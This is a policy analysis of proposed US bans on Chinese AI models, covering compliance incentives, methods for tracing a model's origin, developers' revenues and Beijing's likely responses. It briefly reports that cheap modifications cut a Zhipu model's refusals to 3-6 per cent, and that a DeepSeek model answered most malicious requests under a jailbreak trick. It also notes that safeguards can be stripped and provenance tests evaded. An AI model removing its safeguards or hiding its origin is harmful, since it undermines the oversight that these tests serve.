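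The final argument concerns hacking. According to the committees, an American developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Modifications costing an estimated $4,400 reduced the share of harmful requests that the Zhipu model refused from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. The committees also cite this autumn's breaches of several South Korean banks, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

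These are good reasons to keep Chinese models out of weapons systems and power grids, where one hidden weakness could do great harm, but weaker reasons to ban a travel company from running a Chinese customer service model on American computers. The hacking argument hardly supports a ban on use, since a criminal who downloads Zhipu's model will ignore the ban. To reduce the danger of hacking, someone has to persuade Chinese developers to test their models and hold back the most dangerous ones.

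### Why a permanent ban gives no reason to become safer

Suppose a ban would cost a developer L in lost business, and meeting a safety standard would cost it C. The developer may also doubt that the other side will keep its word. If it thinks compliance has a chance r of restoring access, complying pays when

rL > C.

Under a permanent origin ban r is zero, so complying is never worthwhile. Under a conditional ban with L at 100 and C at 20, complying is worthwhile only if the developer believes r is above one in five. Few Chinese companies have reason to believe that now. Zhipu signed voluntary safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Eight months later the United States put it on the Entity List for helping to modernise China's military. The listing was unrelated to the commitments, and the military concern may well have been justified, but other developers could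 see that signing had not protected Zhipu.

Suspicions about motive lower r further. Lawfare reports a claim by a source close to the administration that leading American AI companies or their allies are lobbying the administration to ban open-weight models. Chinese developers may conclude that their American rivals would find another reason to exclude them.

An origin ban can still give Washington something to bargain with. Washington could offer to lift the ban once Beijing adopted mandatory testing, which would make the ban conditional on action by the Chinese government rather than by the company. So far, however, Washington has spared DeepSeek from the Entity List to keep relations calm, which taught Beijing that it could protect its companies without conceding anything on safety.

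The United States could keep origin bans for sensitive uses and open the rest of the market to Chinese models that meet a safety standard. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (Remler, 2026) likewise argues against both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. Keeping them out of defence systems would give up little leverage, because Chinese developers could expect few sales to the Pentagon anyway. Ordinary businesses are a more valuable market, but the prospect of selling to them would encourage compliance only if Chinese developers believed that meeting the standard would keep that market open. Each extension of the origin bans into it, including the House committees' proposals for contractors and infrastructure, would give them less reason to comply.

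## Tracing a model's origin when its weights are free to download

To limit the American market to models that meet a safety standard, officials would need to know which models companies use. If a travel company pays Moonshot for hosted access, there are contracts and payment records, but there may be no such record if the company downloads the weights or buys software from someone who did.

### From download to customer service

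Suppose a Chinese developer publishes a model that no recognised body has tested, and the model ends up answering an American travel company's customers.

A downloaded model is an exact copy of the original, so anyone who has the file can compute its checksum, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes, and match it against the original's. If a small software firm then trains the model further on customer service conversations, the weights change slightly and the checksum no longer matches, but the two sets of weights are still very similar. Because the original is public, anyone who can open the firm's file can compare them.

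The firm then renames the model and deletes the original licence and documentation. The name no longer indicates the model's origin, but employees and download records still could, and renaming doesn't change the weights.

Next, the firm rents computers from an American cloud company to run the model. The cloud company could check the file if its contract allowed, but the firm's customers can only send requests and read the answers. Finally, the travel company connects the service to its booking records and adds its own instructions. A second model may rewrite the answers before anyone sees them. The traveller gets a few sentences, which are poor evidence of where the model came from. The travel company may not know either unless its supplier tells it. The House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China consider such adapted models far harder to trace than telecoms equipment.

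### Comparing weights

Training starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately end up with different weights even if they use the same data. Further training changes a model's weights only gradually. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses these two facts in a statistical test of whether two models are related. The test matches each internal unit of one model with the most similar unit of the other. In related models, most units match the one in the same position. Matches between unrelated models fall in random positions, so researchers can calculate how likely the observed pattern would be by chance.

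Researchers tested all 210 pairs among 21 models of the same design for shared origin and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One model had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens (word fragments), more than a third of the amount in its ancestor's original training. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from Mistral, descended from Meta's Llama 2.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but defeats this test. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test, which compares how the two models' units respond to the same text. It still worked after they replaced individual layers and retrained them from scratch.

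*AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made no errors in distinguishing 60 related pairs of models from 90 unrelated ones, even after heavy further training or pruning (removing parts of a model to make it smaller). The computation took less than 30 seconds on one graphics card. Some other methods that use weights failed after aggressive pruning in the experiments in *AttnDiff* (2026), while a test based on the model's attention patterns still found a close match. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than the models Zhu and colleagues tested, which had up to 70 billion. The principle should still hold, though the comparison would take longer.

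A law would also have to define how much modification makes a Chinese model count as another developer's. For goods with foreign parts, customs officers often assign origin to the country where the goods were last substantially transformed. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act treat a company that modifies a model as the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training computation. Few customers could afford that for a frontier model, so under a similar rule most adapted versions would still count as the original developer's.

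### Testing a model through its answers

Officials may be able to query a model without seeing its weights. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave models short, random pieces of text and recorded the next token each model predicted. They judged a model to be a descendant of a suspected parent if its predictions matched the parent's significantly more often than they matched those of unrelated models.

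Researchers tried to trace which models were derived from others by prompting more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the links they reported were real, and they found 80 to 90 per cent of the real links. More prompts revealed more descendants but also caused more false alarms, because unrelated models can respond similarly. The models were small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and the researchers assumed that nobody was trying to evade the test.

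*SoK* (2025), a review of methods for identifying models, found less encouraging results when it compared eight methods, not including the one from Nikolić and colleagues, on 149 models in 1,937 pairs. With each method set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unrelated pairs, the best method that used weights found 99 per cent of related pairs, while the best that used only the models' answers found 36 per cent. After ordinary further training, three of the four methods that used only answers did little better than guessing.

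Suppose a regulator checks 1,000 customer service tools, of which 100 run a banned model. At those rates, the best test of a tool's answers would catch 36 of the 100 and wrongly flag 9 other tools. The best test of its weights would catch 99 and also wrongly flag 9. Tests of answers could therefore help officials choose which companies to audit, but they are too weak to justify a fine.

A developer's records of the order in which it used its training data allow a stronger test. Models retain the last part of that data best, and their descendants inherit this pattern. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, checked over 40 further-trained models against the order of their ancestors' training data. In all but six cases, the chance that unrelated models would match this closely was around one in 100 million or less. A developer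 seeking certification could give a regulator these records in confidence, but one avoiding the rules would have no reason to.

### Marks placed by the developer

Developers can also mark their models deliberately. A text watermark slightly changes which words a model chooses, so that software can recognise the text. This works for hosted models, but someone who runs downloaded weights can leave the watermark out. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) describes text watermarks as insufficient for establishing which model someone has used.

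A developer can instead train the model to give particular answers to secret prompts. *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained 1,024 of these prompt-and-answer pairs, or fingerprints, into a version of Llama, then averaged its weights with those of an unmarked model. At least 95 per cent of the fingerprints survived when the marked model made up 90 per cent of the mixture.

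The durability of fingerprints helps enforce a ban, but it could mislead a buyer who wants a safe model, because a customer can strip out a certified model's safeguards and leave its fingerprints in place. A safety certificate should therefore apply to an exact file, which anyone can verify with a checksum, and adapted versions may need new tests. A ban has to cover both the original model and any models derived from it, or developers could escape it with a day's further training.

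### When only the answers pass on

Comparing weights cannot reveal distillation, in which one model is trained on another's answers. The trained model picks up some of the other model's abilities but none of its weights. For example, DeepSeek has published versions of Meta's Llama that it trained on answers from its R1 model. A comparison of weights would trace them to Llama, an American model, although a Chinese company made them.

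Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, used a student model's behaviour to identify its teacher. They measured how much more likely the student was than an earlier version of itself to produce each possible teacher's answers. Given four possible teachers, they identified the right one for all 19 students they had trained themselves. Given ten, they identified R1 as the teacher of all seven publicly available models in their main test.

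It was harder to tell whether a model had learned from any of the suspected teachers. The researchers were right 83 per cent of the time about new students of familiar teachers, but only 61 per cent about unfamiliar teachers, where guessing would score 50 per cent. When they used only R1's final answers, without its written reasoning, they could not identify it as the teacher of any of the models. This matters less for open-weight teachers, because anyone can run them and record the reasoning. It is a bigger obstacle to proving that a Chinese developer copied a closed American model, which the Treasury's threatened sanctions would require.

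*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) proposes marking a model's answers so that other models trained on them carry a detectable trace, with little loss of quality. American companies could use this to protect their hosted models. The method would not help trace models trained on an open-weight model's answers, because anyone who runs the weights themselves can produce unmarked answers.

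### Asking companies what they use

Officials can often learn more about a model's origin by asking the company that uses it than by testing the model. The two House committees used document requests, briefings and internal evaluation records to examine Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb says it mostly uses American models and runs open versions of any Chinese ones through approved American providers, according to 商傳媒's *防堵技術滲透 川普政府擬強制美企公開是否採用中國AI模型* (2026), a Taiwanese news report.

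The plan described in *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* would make companies disclose which Chinese AI they use, but they can disclose only what they know. The rule would therefore work better if suppliers also had to declare which models their products contain. Many software companies already give customers a "bill of materials", a list of the components in a program, and common formats for these lists have fields for AI models. If every supplier named the model it started from, a travel company, for example, could trace its AI service agent back to the original download.

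Such declarations resemble the catch documents that travel with fish. Officials can check catch documents by comparing the amount of fish sold with the amount landed, but this does not work for models because one download can supply any number of copies. However, an auditor with access to the weights can check a declaration against the model itself, whereas inspecting a fish does not reveal whether the boat that caught it had a quota.

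Listing the approved models would be simpler than listing the banned ones. A company would then have to show an auditor that its model matches or descends from an approved one, so the auditor would not have to trace the ancestry of every unfamiliar file. But a company that had trained its own small model would need some way to prove it had done so, or the rule would penalise it for no good reason.

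Cloud companies could check more models than any other business. When they sell ready-made access to a model, they choose the model and can compare its weights with known ones. But when they only rent out computers, they don't normally look at what their customers run, and inspecting customers' files would raise much the same fears about trade secrets that chemical companies had about inspections.

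### What a ban could reach

| Use of the model | How officials could find it | Likely reach of a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Paid access from the Chinese developer | Payments and network connections | High |
| Paid access through an American cloud company | The company's list of models, audits | High |
| Large companies and public bodies | Disclosure, purchasing records, audits | High |
| Small companies running their own copies | Complaints and whistleblowers | Low |
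| Private copies | Searches of individual computers | Very low |
| Use in countries outside the agreement | Cooperation from those governments | Almost none |

Critics of a ban cite the bottom half of this table. Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, raises the objection that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. The objection is right if the ban aims to keep the model out of the country, because a hacker needs only one copy, and someone can share it again after every website has removed it.

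If the aim is to cost the developer money, the ban mainly has to reach customers who pay. Suppose it reaches a share e of the business that the developer would lose under a perfectly enforced ban. Using the earlier symbols, meeting the safety standard then pays when

reL > C.

With L at 100, C at 20 and perfect enforcement, the developer had to believe that its chance of regaining access was above 20 per cent. If the ban reaches only 70 per cent of the business, that threshold rises to about 29 per cent. The incentive is weaker but remains, even though thousands of hobbyists keep their copies.

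However, developers do not always earn money from their visible users. If Airbnb runs an open version of Qwen through an American provider, Alibaba may earn nothing from it, and a ban would hurt Airbnb more than Alibaba. The new Chinese licences that require separate deals with large users may change this, because an auditor could ask to see the contracts and a ban could cost the developer income.

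Supporters of a ban can reply that regulated businesses mostly comply even when policing is imperfect. A company that saves $1 million a year by using a banned model would lose money on average if its chance of a $10 million fine were above 10% a year. Large companies also have auditors, government contracts they could lose, and employees who might report them. In the 1990s, garages went on buying smuggled CFCs long after the big manufacturers had switched to substitutes.

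This argument is persuasive for companies the size of Airbnb, especially if an approved model can do the same job at a similar price. It is less persuasive for a start-up whose product depends on the cheapest model available and which may close before anyone audits it. A supplier abroad can also run the banned model on its own computers and sell only the finished service. The American customer would then have to take the supplier's word for which model it was using, and American officials could not inspect the weights without help from the supplier's government.

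## What Chinese developers would lose and what compliance would cost them

A conditional ban can cost a developer only what it earns in the countries that impose the ban. The leading Chinese developers' foreign earnings are growing very fast but are still far smaller than their models' popularity suggests.

### Revenue firm by firm

MiniMax and Zhipu have traded on the Hong Kong stock exchange since January 2026 and must publish accounts. MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports revenue of $116.6 million, nearly four times that of a year earlier. The company earned 60.8 per cent of this outside mainland China. That share fell from 71.8 per cent because sales at home grew even faster than sales abroad.

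Zhipu, now officially called Z.AI, earned 954 million yuan (about $142 million) in the same period, according to its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). The announcement does not include a figure for how much came from abroad, but Dolphin Research reports that developers in 196 countries were paying for Zhipu's coding service by March.

Figures for the unlisted companies come from the press. Moonshot told investors early in the year that its overseas revenue had passed its domestic revenue, according to Cheng's *Moonshot AI sees overseas revenue surge as Kimi K2.5 gains traction abroad*. LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO*, a Chinese report on Moonshot's planned share listing, also cites an estimate of DeepSeek's revenue.

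| Developer | Revenue in 2026 | Share from abroad | Share from hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $117 million, January to June | 61% | Nearly all |
| Zhipu | $142 million, January to June | Not disclosed | 86.5% |
| Moonshot | Above $300 million a year at June's rate | More than half | Probably most |
| DeepSeek | About $71 million, January to July | Unknown | Unknown |

The Moonshot figure is an "ARR", which can mean either annual recurring revenue from subscriptions or an annual run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. LatePost notes that Zhipu and MiniMax have not clearly explained which they mean. MiniMax's ARR passed $800 million in August, although the company had earned only $117 million in the first half of the year. Both numbers can be right if sales were rising quickly, but the larger one is what MiniMax would earn in a year if sales stayed at August's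 level.

Losing foreign sales of its Qwen models would matter much less to Alibaba than a similar loss would to MiniMax, because Alibaba's main businesses are online shopping and cloud computing.

### Downloads and use are not revenue

*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) reports that by March 2026 developers had published more than 100,000 adapted versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, making it the largest family of models there. Qwen has therefore spread widely among developers, but the count doesn't measure how often anyone runs those versions, and Alibaba may earn nothing from them.

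Usage figures can be unrepresentative. Chinese models took the top three places in October on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can choose among many companies' models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use there. But OpenRouter attracts customers who compare prices, and its figures leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

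Heavy use can also bring in little money. Zhipu's GLM-5.3-Flash costs a tenth as much as the company's earlier GLM-5.2, so Zhipu needs ten times the usage to earn the same revenue. Before the official release, Zhipu offered the model anonymously as Ox-Alpha on OpenRouter and another platform, and it became the most-used model on both within a week.

Airbnb is the clearest example of a company using Chinese models without paying their developers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that customised Qwen models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts and summarise roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. The food delivery company DoorDash has used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost it at least $5,000 each to run. Both companies told congressional investigators that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing.

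The burden of a ban would therefore fall mainly on the two users. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model it had built into a larger system could take six months. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, has called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026).

### How free weights earn money

Most of the revenue comes from customers who would rather not run a large model themselves. They try the free version or read about it, then pay the developer for hosted access. Free weights also attract outside programmers, whose improvements help the developer. Luong describes a loop in which wide adoption speeds up improvement, which leads to further adoption.

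Developers are now trying to charge companies that host their models for others. Sacra's *Moonshot's Overseas Agent Testbed* describes the licence for Kimi K2, released in July 2025, as a way for Moonshot to reach foreign developers without building a full business abroad. Under that licence, the largest commercial users only had to display the model's name. The newer licences that require separate deals give developers a chance to charge such users. Moonshot has been discussing letting Microsoft, Amazon and Google host Kimi in return for a share of revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026). It wants 30 per cent, according to a Tencent Technology headline accompanying LatePost's article. Zhipu has explored similar deals with foreign hosting companies for models whose weights it does not publish.

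These deals would make the developers much more vulnerable to a ban. If the three cloud companies sold $100 million of access to Kimi, Moonshot would receive $30 million, and the cloud companies would pay for the computers. MiniMax pays for its own computing, and in the first half of 2026 it kept only about $18 of every $100 in revenue after the direct costs of serving customers. Losing $100 million of sales through American clouds could therefore hurt a developer more than losing $100 million of direct sales. American officials could also enforce the ban easily, since they would only have to deal with three large American companies.

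For now, investors matter more to Chinese developers than customers do. Zhipu raised HK$31.4 billion by selling new shares in July, more than 28 times its revenue for the previous six months. MiniMax raised HK$16 billion the same month, according to Reuters' *China's MiniMax sees revenue nearly quadruple in first half*. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4.3 billion at the end of 2025 to $35 billion in July, and it was then seeking investment at a valuation of $50 billion. Investors buying at these prices are presumably counting on large future sales abroad. A 10 per cent fall from a $50 billion valuation would cost Moonshot's owners $5 billion, five times the company's 2026 revenue as given in Sacra's *Moonshot AI*.

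A ban might not frighten investors that much. Zhipu raised its HK$31.4 billion eighteen months after the United States put it on the Entity List. A ban on using its models would threaten sales more directly than that listing did, but many investors may already expect one.

### When complying pays

Suppose a developer has revenue of 100 a year, of which 40 comes from abroad, including 20 from a coalition of countries that ban models without a safety certificate. If the ban blocks 60 per cent of its business in the coalition, the developer loses 12. If testing and delayed releases would cost it 9, complying leaves it 3 better off.

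That assumes compliance is certain to restore access. If it is not, complying is worthwhile only if the developer believes r, the chance of regaining the market, is above 9/12, or 75 per cent.

If the coalition supplies only 5 of the developer's revenue, the ban costs the developer 3, so it would lose money by spending 9 to avoid the ban, even when r is 100 per cent. A coalition could therefore persuade the developers that sell most to it to comply and have no effect on the others, including one whose dangerous model spreads mainly through free downloads.

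A shortage of computing power would shrink the loss further. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot paused new subscriptions so it could keep serving existing customers. A developer with a waiting list can use the computers that served its American customers to serve people on the list. If it replaced half of the lost 12, the ban would cost it only 6, and complying would no longer be worthwhile. The shortage should matter less as developers obtain more chips.

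### A rough calculation for MiniMax

MiniMax is the only one of these developers whose accounts allow a similar calculation. According to its draft prospectus, 26.9 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from mainland China, 24.3 per cent from Singapore, 20.4 per cent from the United States and 28.4 per cent from elsewhere. The American share was about 28 per cent of revenue from outside the mainland. If that proportion still held in the first half of 2026, MiniMax earned about $19.8 million from the United States in that period.

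The table shows six-month figures in millions of dollars, assuming that a ban covers 60 per cent of sales and that every sale has the company's average gross margin of 17.9 per cent (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers).

| Countries with a ban | MiniMax's revenue there | Revenue lost | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 19.8 | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| Also countries supplying half of "everywhere else" | 33.5 | 20.1 | 3.6 |
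| Also Singapore | 57.1 | 34.3 | 6.1 |

To comply, MiniMax would need staff to test each model for dangerous abilities, deal with outside auditors, report incidents and protect the weights from theft. Its 568 employees cost $68.9 million in the first half of 2026, or about $121,000 each, so a safety team of 20 would cost about $2.4 million every six months. Computing time and auditors' fees might bring the total to $3 million, although a strict standard could cost far more. MiniMax spent $297 million on research and development in the same period, so $3 million would add about 1 per cent to that spending.

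MiniMax would lose less gross profit from an American ban alone than compliance would cost it. The ban would cost more than compliance if more countries joined it or if MiniMax's sales grew. At August's rate of sales, with the same margin and mix of customers, an American ban would cost MiniMax about $7.3 million of gross profit every six months.

But delay becomes more expensive as sales grow. If a new model raises total sales by a fifth, holding it back for a month would cost MiniMax about $2.4 million in gross profit at August's rate. Two such delays in six months, plus the $3 million for testing, would cost $7.8 million and make compliance slightly unprofitable again. The company could release the model in China immediately and delay it only abroad, but not if it also publishes the weights, because anyone in the world could then use them. A standard that approves models within a week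 or two would therefore be much more attractive than one that takes months.

Gross profit may also be the wrong measure for MiniMax, which lost $358 million in half a year. The company is trying to grow, and its investors reward sales. If we count lost revenue instead of lost gross profit, complying is worth the cost in every row of the table.

All this assumes that the standard lets MiniMax keep publishing weights. Because users can remove a published model's safeguards, a strict standard might forbid developers from releasing the weights of their most capable models. A developer would then lose the free distribution that brings it customers and outside improvements. That loss could easily cost more than the testing, except for developers that already planned to withhold their best models' weights.

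### What the companies already do

Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 organised by the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese trade body with close ties to the government. They promised to test models before release, make staff responsible for safety, protect their data and systems, and be more open about their models. The commitments are voluntary and don't set a level of danger at which a company must withhold a model.

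The international commitments Zhipu had signed in Seoul that May were more demanding. Signatories promised to publish a framework defining the level at which risks become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The frameworks were due by a summit in Paris in February 2025, and Zhipu missed the deadline.

Zhipu describes some safety work in its 2026 accounts. It says Chinese security teams attack its models before it publishes the weights, outside professionals assess the models' most dangerous abilities, and only verified researchers can use the most sensitive hacking functions. It has also used its models to find 2,436 software vulnerabilities, which it reports to Chinese national databases. This is more than a token effort, but Zhipu does not name the outside assessors in the accounts or state what result would have stopped a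 release.

In September 2025 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. More recently, the US standards agency NIST identified Zhipu's newest model as the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. Zhipu advertises its models' high scores on hacking tests.

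These results suggest that the cost of compliance would vary a lot. Zhipu already pays for some of the testing a standard would require, so an outside audit would add relatively little to its costs. Fixing the problems auditors found could be much more expensive.

### Whether foreign pressure has changed anything

There are a few signs that Chinese developers will make changes to gain market access or outside approval. DeepSeek revised its privacy policy to get back into South Korean app stores. For its paper on the R1 model, published in Nature in September 2025, it added information about its training data and the model's safety in response to peer reviewers' comments. Zhipu argues in its accounts that outside confirmation of its security work helps business customers decide whether to use its models. But these changes demanded little of the companies, and none involved delaying or withholding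 a model.

American customers have mostly protected themselves instead. Running Alibaba's model on American servers helps Airbnb keep user data out of China but does not make the model safer. Airbnb also has no contract with Alibaba in which it could demand safety tests.

Moonshot's proposed deals with the cloud companies could change this. Microsoft, for example, could refuse to host Kimi until an outside body had tested it, and Moonshot would risk losing a payment if it didn't comply. MacCarthy proposes legally requiring cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to check that a foreign open model has passed American safety tests before they distribute it.

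### Influence in Beijing

The American chemical makers who lobbied the Senate in 1997 exported more than $60 billion of goods a year. MiniMax and Zhipu together earned about $259 million in the first half of 2026, including their sales in China, so lost exports alone would give them only a weak argument for lobbying the Chinese government.

Chinese developers also depend on their government. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading developers receive support from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. Moonshot had to move its legal home from abroad to mainland China to satisfy regulators before it could apply to list its shares. Its investors include the state-controlled China Mobile. A company in this position will hesitate to campaign for a foreign safety regime that officials dislike.

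Chinese companies can still win changes to rules that burden them. In April 2023 China's internet regulator proposed that developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data. After companies and academics objected, the final rules that July required only effective steps to improve accuracy, and exempted models not offered to the public. Developers might have similar success if they presented foreign certification as a way to sell more abroad. Alibaba and Tencent, which both own shares in Moonshot, would have more influence than the start-ups.

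Beijing could also forbid developers to accept foreign audits, perhaps to protect trade secrets or to stop other governments from setting terms for Chinese companies. The developer in the earlier example would then have no way to avoid losing 12. Permission to comply would be worth only 3 a year to it, too little to justify a quarrel with Beijing that might end its access to cheap computing power.

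A coalition could work around part of such a prohibition. Its own testers can examine an open-weight model without the developer's help, as with Kimi K3. They can also test a hosted model by sending it requests, though less thoroughly. Members could also accept results from a Chinese laboratory whose methods they had checked. But nobody can check from outside how well a company guards its unpublished weights or whether it reports its accidents. If the standard covered those things and Beijing refused to allow inspections, the conditional ban would work like an origin ban.

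## How the Chinese government might respond

If a coalition closed its markets to Chinese models that met no safety standard, Beijing could comply, find substitutes for what it had lost, retaliate, or organise a rival group of countries. It could do several of these at once, as it has in disputes over carbon, computer chips and rare earths.

### Compliance and the European carbon charge

The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) is a useful precedent because it makes access to a rich market more expensive for Chinese factories that pay no carbon price. Importers pay a charge on the emissions from making foreign steel, aluminium, cement and a few other goods, minus any carbon price the manufacturer has already paid at home. The European Commission announced the mechanism in December 2019 and proposed the law on 14 July 2021. Importers had to report emissions from October 2023, and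 the charge applies to goods imported since 1 January 2026.

China's national carbon market opened on 16 July 2021, two days after the Commission's proposal, but the timing was a coincidence. China had started regional trial markets in 2013, and President Xi Jinping had promised a national one in 2015. In 2016 officials listed eight industries for it, including steel, building materials and non-ferrous metals, though at first it covered only power generation.

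The better evidence of European influence came in March 2025, when the government announced, after years of delay, that it would add steel, cement and aluminium to its national carbon market. CBAM covers all three, but not paper or aviation, which the government left for later. But the three industries are also among China's largest sources of emissions, so Beijing had good reason to choose them even without CBAM.

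Chinese officials have never accepted CBAM's carbon charge. In July 2021 an environment ministry spokesman, Liu Youbin, called it a unilateral measure that violated WTO principles. Officials explain the expansion of China's carbon market mainly by citing the country's own climate targets. Chinese researchers more readily link the expansion to CBAM, and some argue that China should collect carbon payments itself instead of leaving the money to Europe. CBAM probably influenced the order and timing of a policy that China already had.

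Compliance also cost little at first. For 2024, companies in the new industries received free allowances equal to their verified emissions. Chinese allowances traded below 100 yuan (about €12) a tonne in 2025, while European ones mostly cost €60 to €85, so exporters to Europe could deduct little.

The government might likewise condemn a foreign AI standard in public while adjusting its own rules to fit. Exporters could also avoid changing much. A Chinese aluminium company can send its cleanest metal to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere, and an AI developer could certify one model for export and leave its others untested. A domestic carbon price at least keeps money in China, whereas a foreign safety audit brings in no revenue and might expose valuable technology.

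### The rules Beijing already has

In some respects, China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it generally has to pass a security assessment and register the model with the internet regulator. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks and sets out a test of at least 2,000 questions. At least 90 per cent of sampled answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of those on a separate list of forbidden questions.

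Most of the 31 risks concern political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct. A chatbot could pass and still be able to help someone build a biological weapon. The government's AI Safety Governance Framework, which it revised in September 2025, discusses weapons and loss of human control, but it is guidance and sets no limit that would block a release. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 call for better monitoring of AI risks but specify no tests for them.

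Beijing has its own reasons to tighten controls on Chinese AI models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes officials as deeply worried that Anthropic's Mythos could exploit weaknesses in Chinese software. It also cites a May meeting of Chinese legal experts, who suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools, security reviews for more advanced ones, and a ban on publishing the most sensitive frontier models or letting foreigners use them. Their proposals appeared in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court.

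On 16 October two ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse such as software that writes and modifies its own malicious code. According to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026), the thresholds for large models include training with 10²⁶ operations, having at least 2 trillion parameters, or placing in the world's top ten in certain rankings. Moonshot's Kimi K3 exceeds the size threshold, but the controls would not cover it because the draft excludes technology that is already public.

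These are thresholds for controlling exports, and a model above them could still go on sale in China without being tested for dangerous abilities. But the regulator already decides which chatbots the public may use, so it could add such a test without a treaty or a new agency. If it added one after a foreign ban, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the ban was the cause, just as they struggle to tell how much the trade ban and the fund each contributed to China joining the ozone treaty.

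### What chip controls did

The United States has tested the effect of denying China an input to AI. Asia Times (2026) traces the controls from 2019, when Washington barred the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines. The United States restricted exports of Nvidia's best AI chips in October 2022 and extended the limits on machines a year later. Chinese companies responded by buying second-hand machines, smuggling chips and training models in Southeast Asian data centres.

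The controls limited China's supply of chips. A United Nations scientific panel estimated that the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). But the controls also strengthened the case in Beijing for self-sufficiency. In May 2024 the government set up its third national chip fund, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). In mid-2025 Washington let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip, but Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Renewed access to American chips is a weaker reward for joining a safety regime once a government has decided to do without them.

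Washington has since restricted Chinese companies' access to rented computing power. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas computing power.

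A chip shortage slows Moonshot down whether or not anyone changes their mind about safety, while a foreign import ban leaves its ability to train models mostly intact and matters only if the lost sales persuade someone to comply. Chip restrictions can also lose their force as China makes more of its own chips. Suppose China needs 100 units of computing power a year and makes 40. If its output grows by 30 per cent a year and its needs stay the same, it can supply itself after four years, and threatening to withhold chips no longer gives other countries leverage. If its needs grow as fast as its output, it remains dependent. An import ban creates no comparable opening for a Chinese supplier, though developers can look for customers elsewhere.

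Chip controls also give some Chinese companies a reason to want the controls to continue. Every Nvidia chip that China can't buy is a possible sale for Huawei, which has little reason to lobby for an agreement that would bring Nvidia back. An import ban on models hurts Chinese developers without creating a Chinese industry that profits from it. This gives the ban an advantage in drawing China into a safety regime, but it does much less than chip controls to slow dangerous development if China refuses to join.

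Chinese commentators mostly deny that either kind of pressure will work. In the Global Times article *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), Zhou Mi of the Chinese Academy of International Trade and Economic Cooperation argues that a ban on Chinese models would be hard to enforce and would hurt American companies that benefit from them. Although a state newspaper can be expected to print such views, Zhou's point about enforcement is consistent with the difficulty of tracing downloaded weights.

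### Rare earths and withheld models

China's strongest means of retaliation lie outside AI. It processes around 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of cars, missiles and electronics. In April 2025 it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, and shortages soon halted some car production abroad. On 9 October it announced much wider controls, ten days after the United States extended its export blacklists to companies owned by blacklisted firms.

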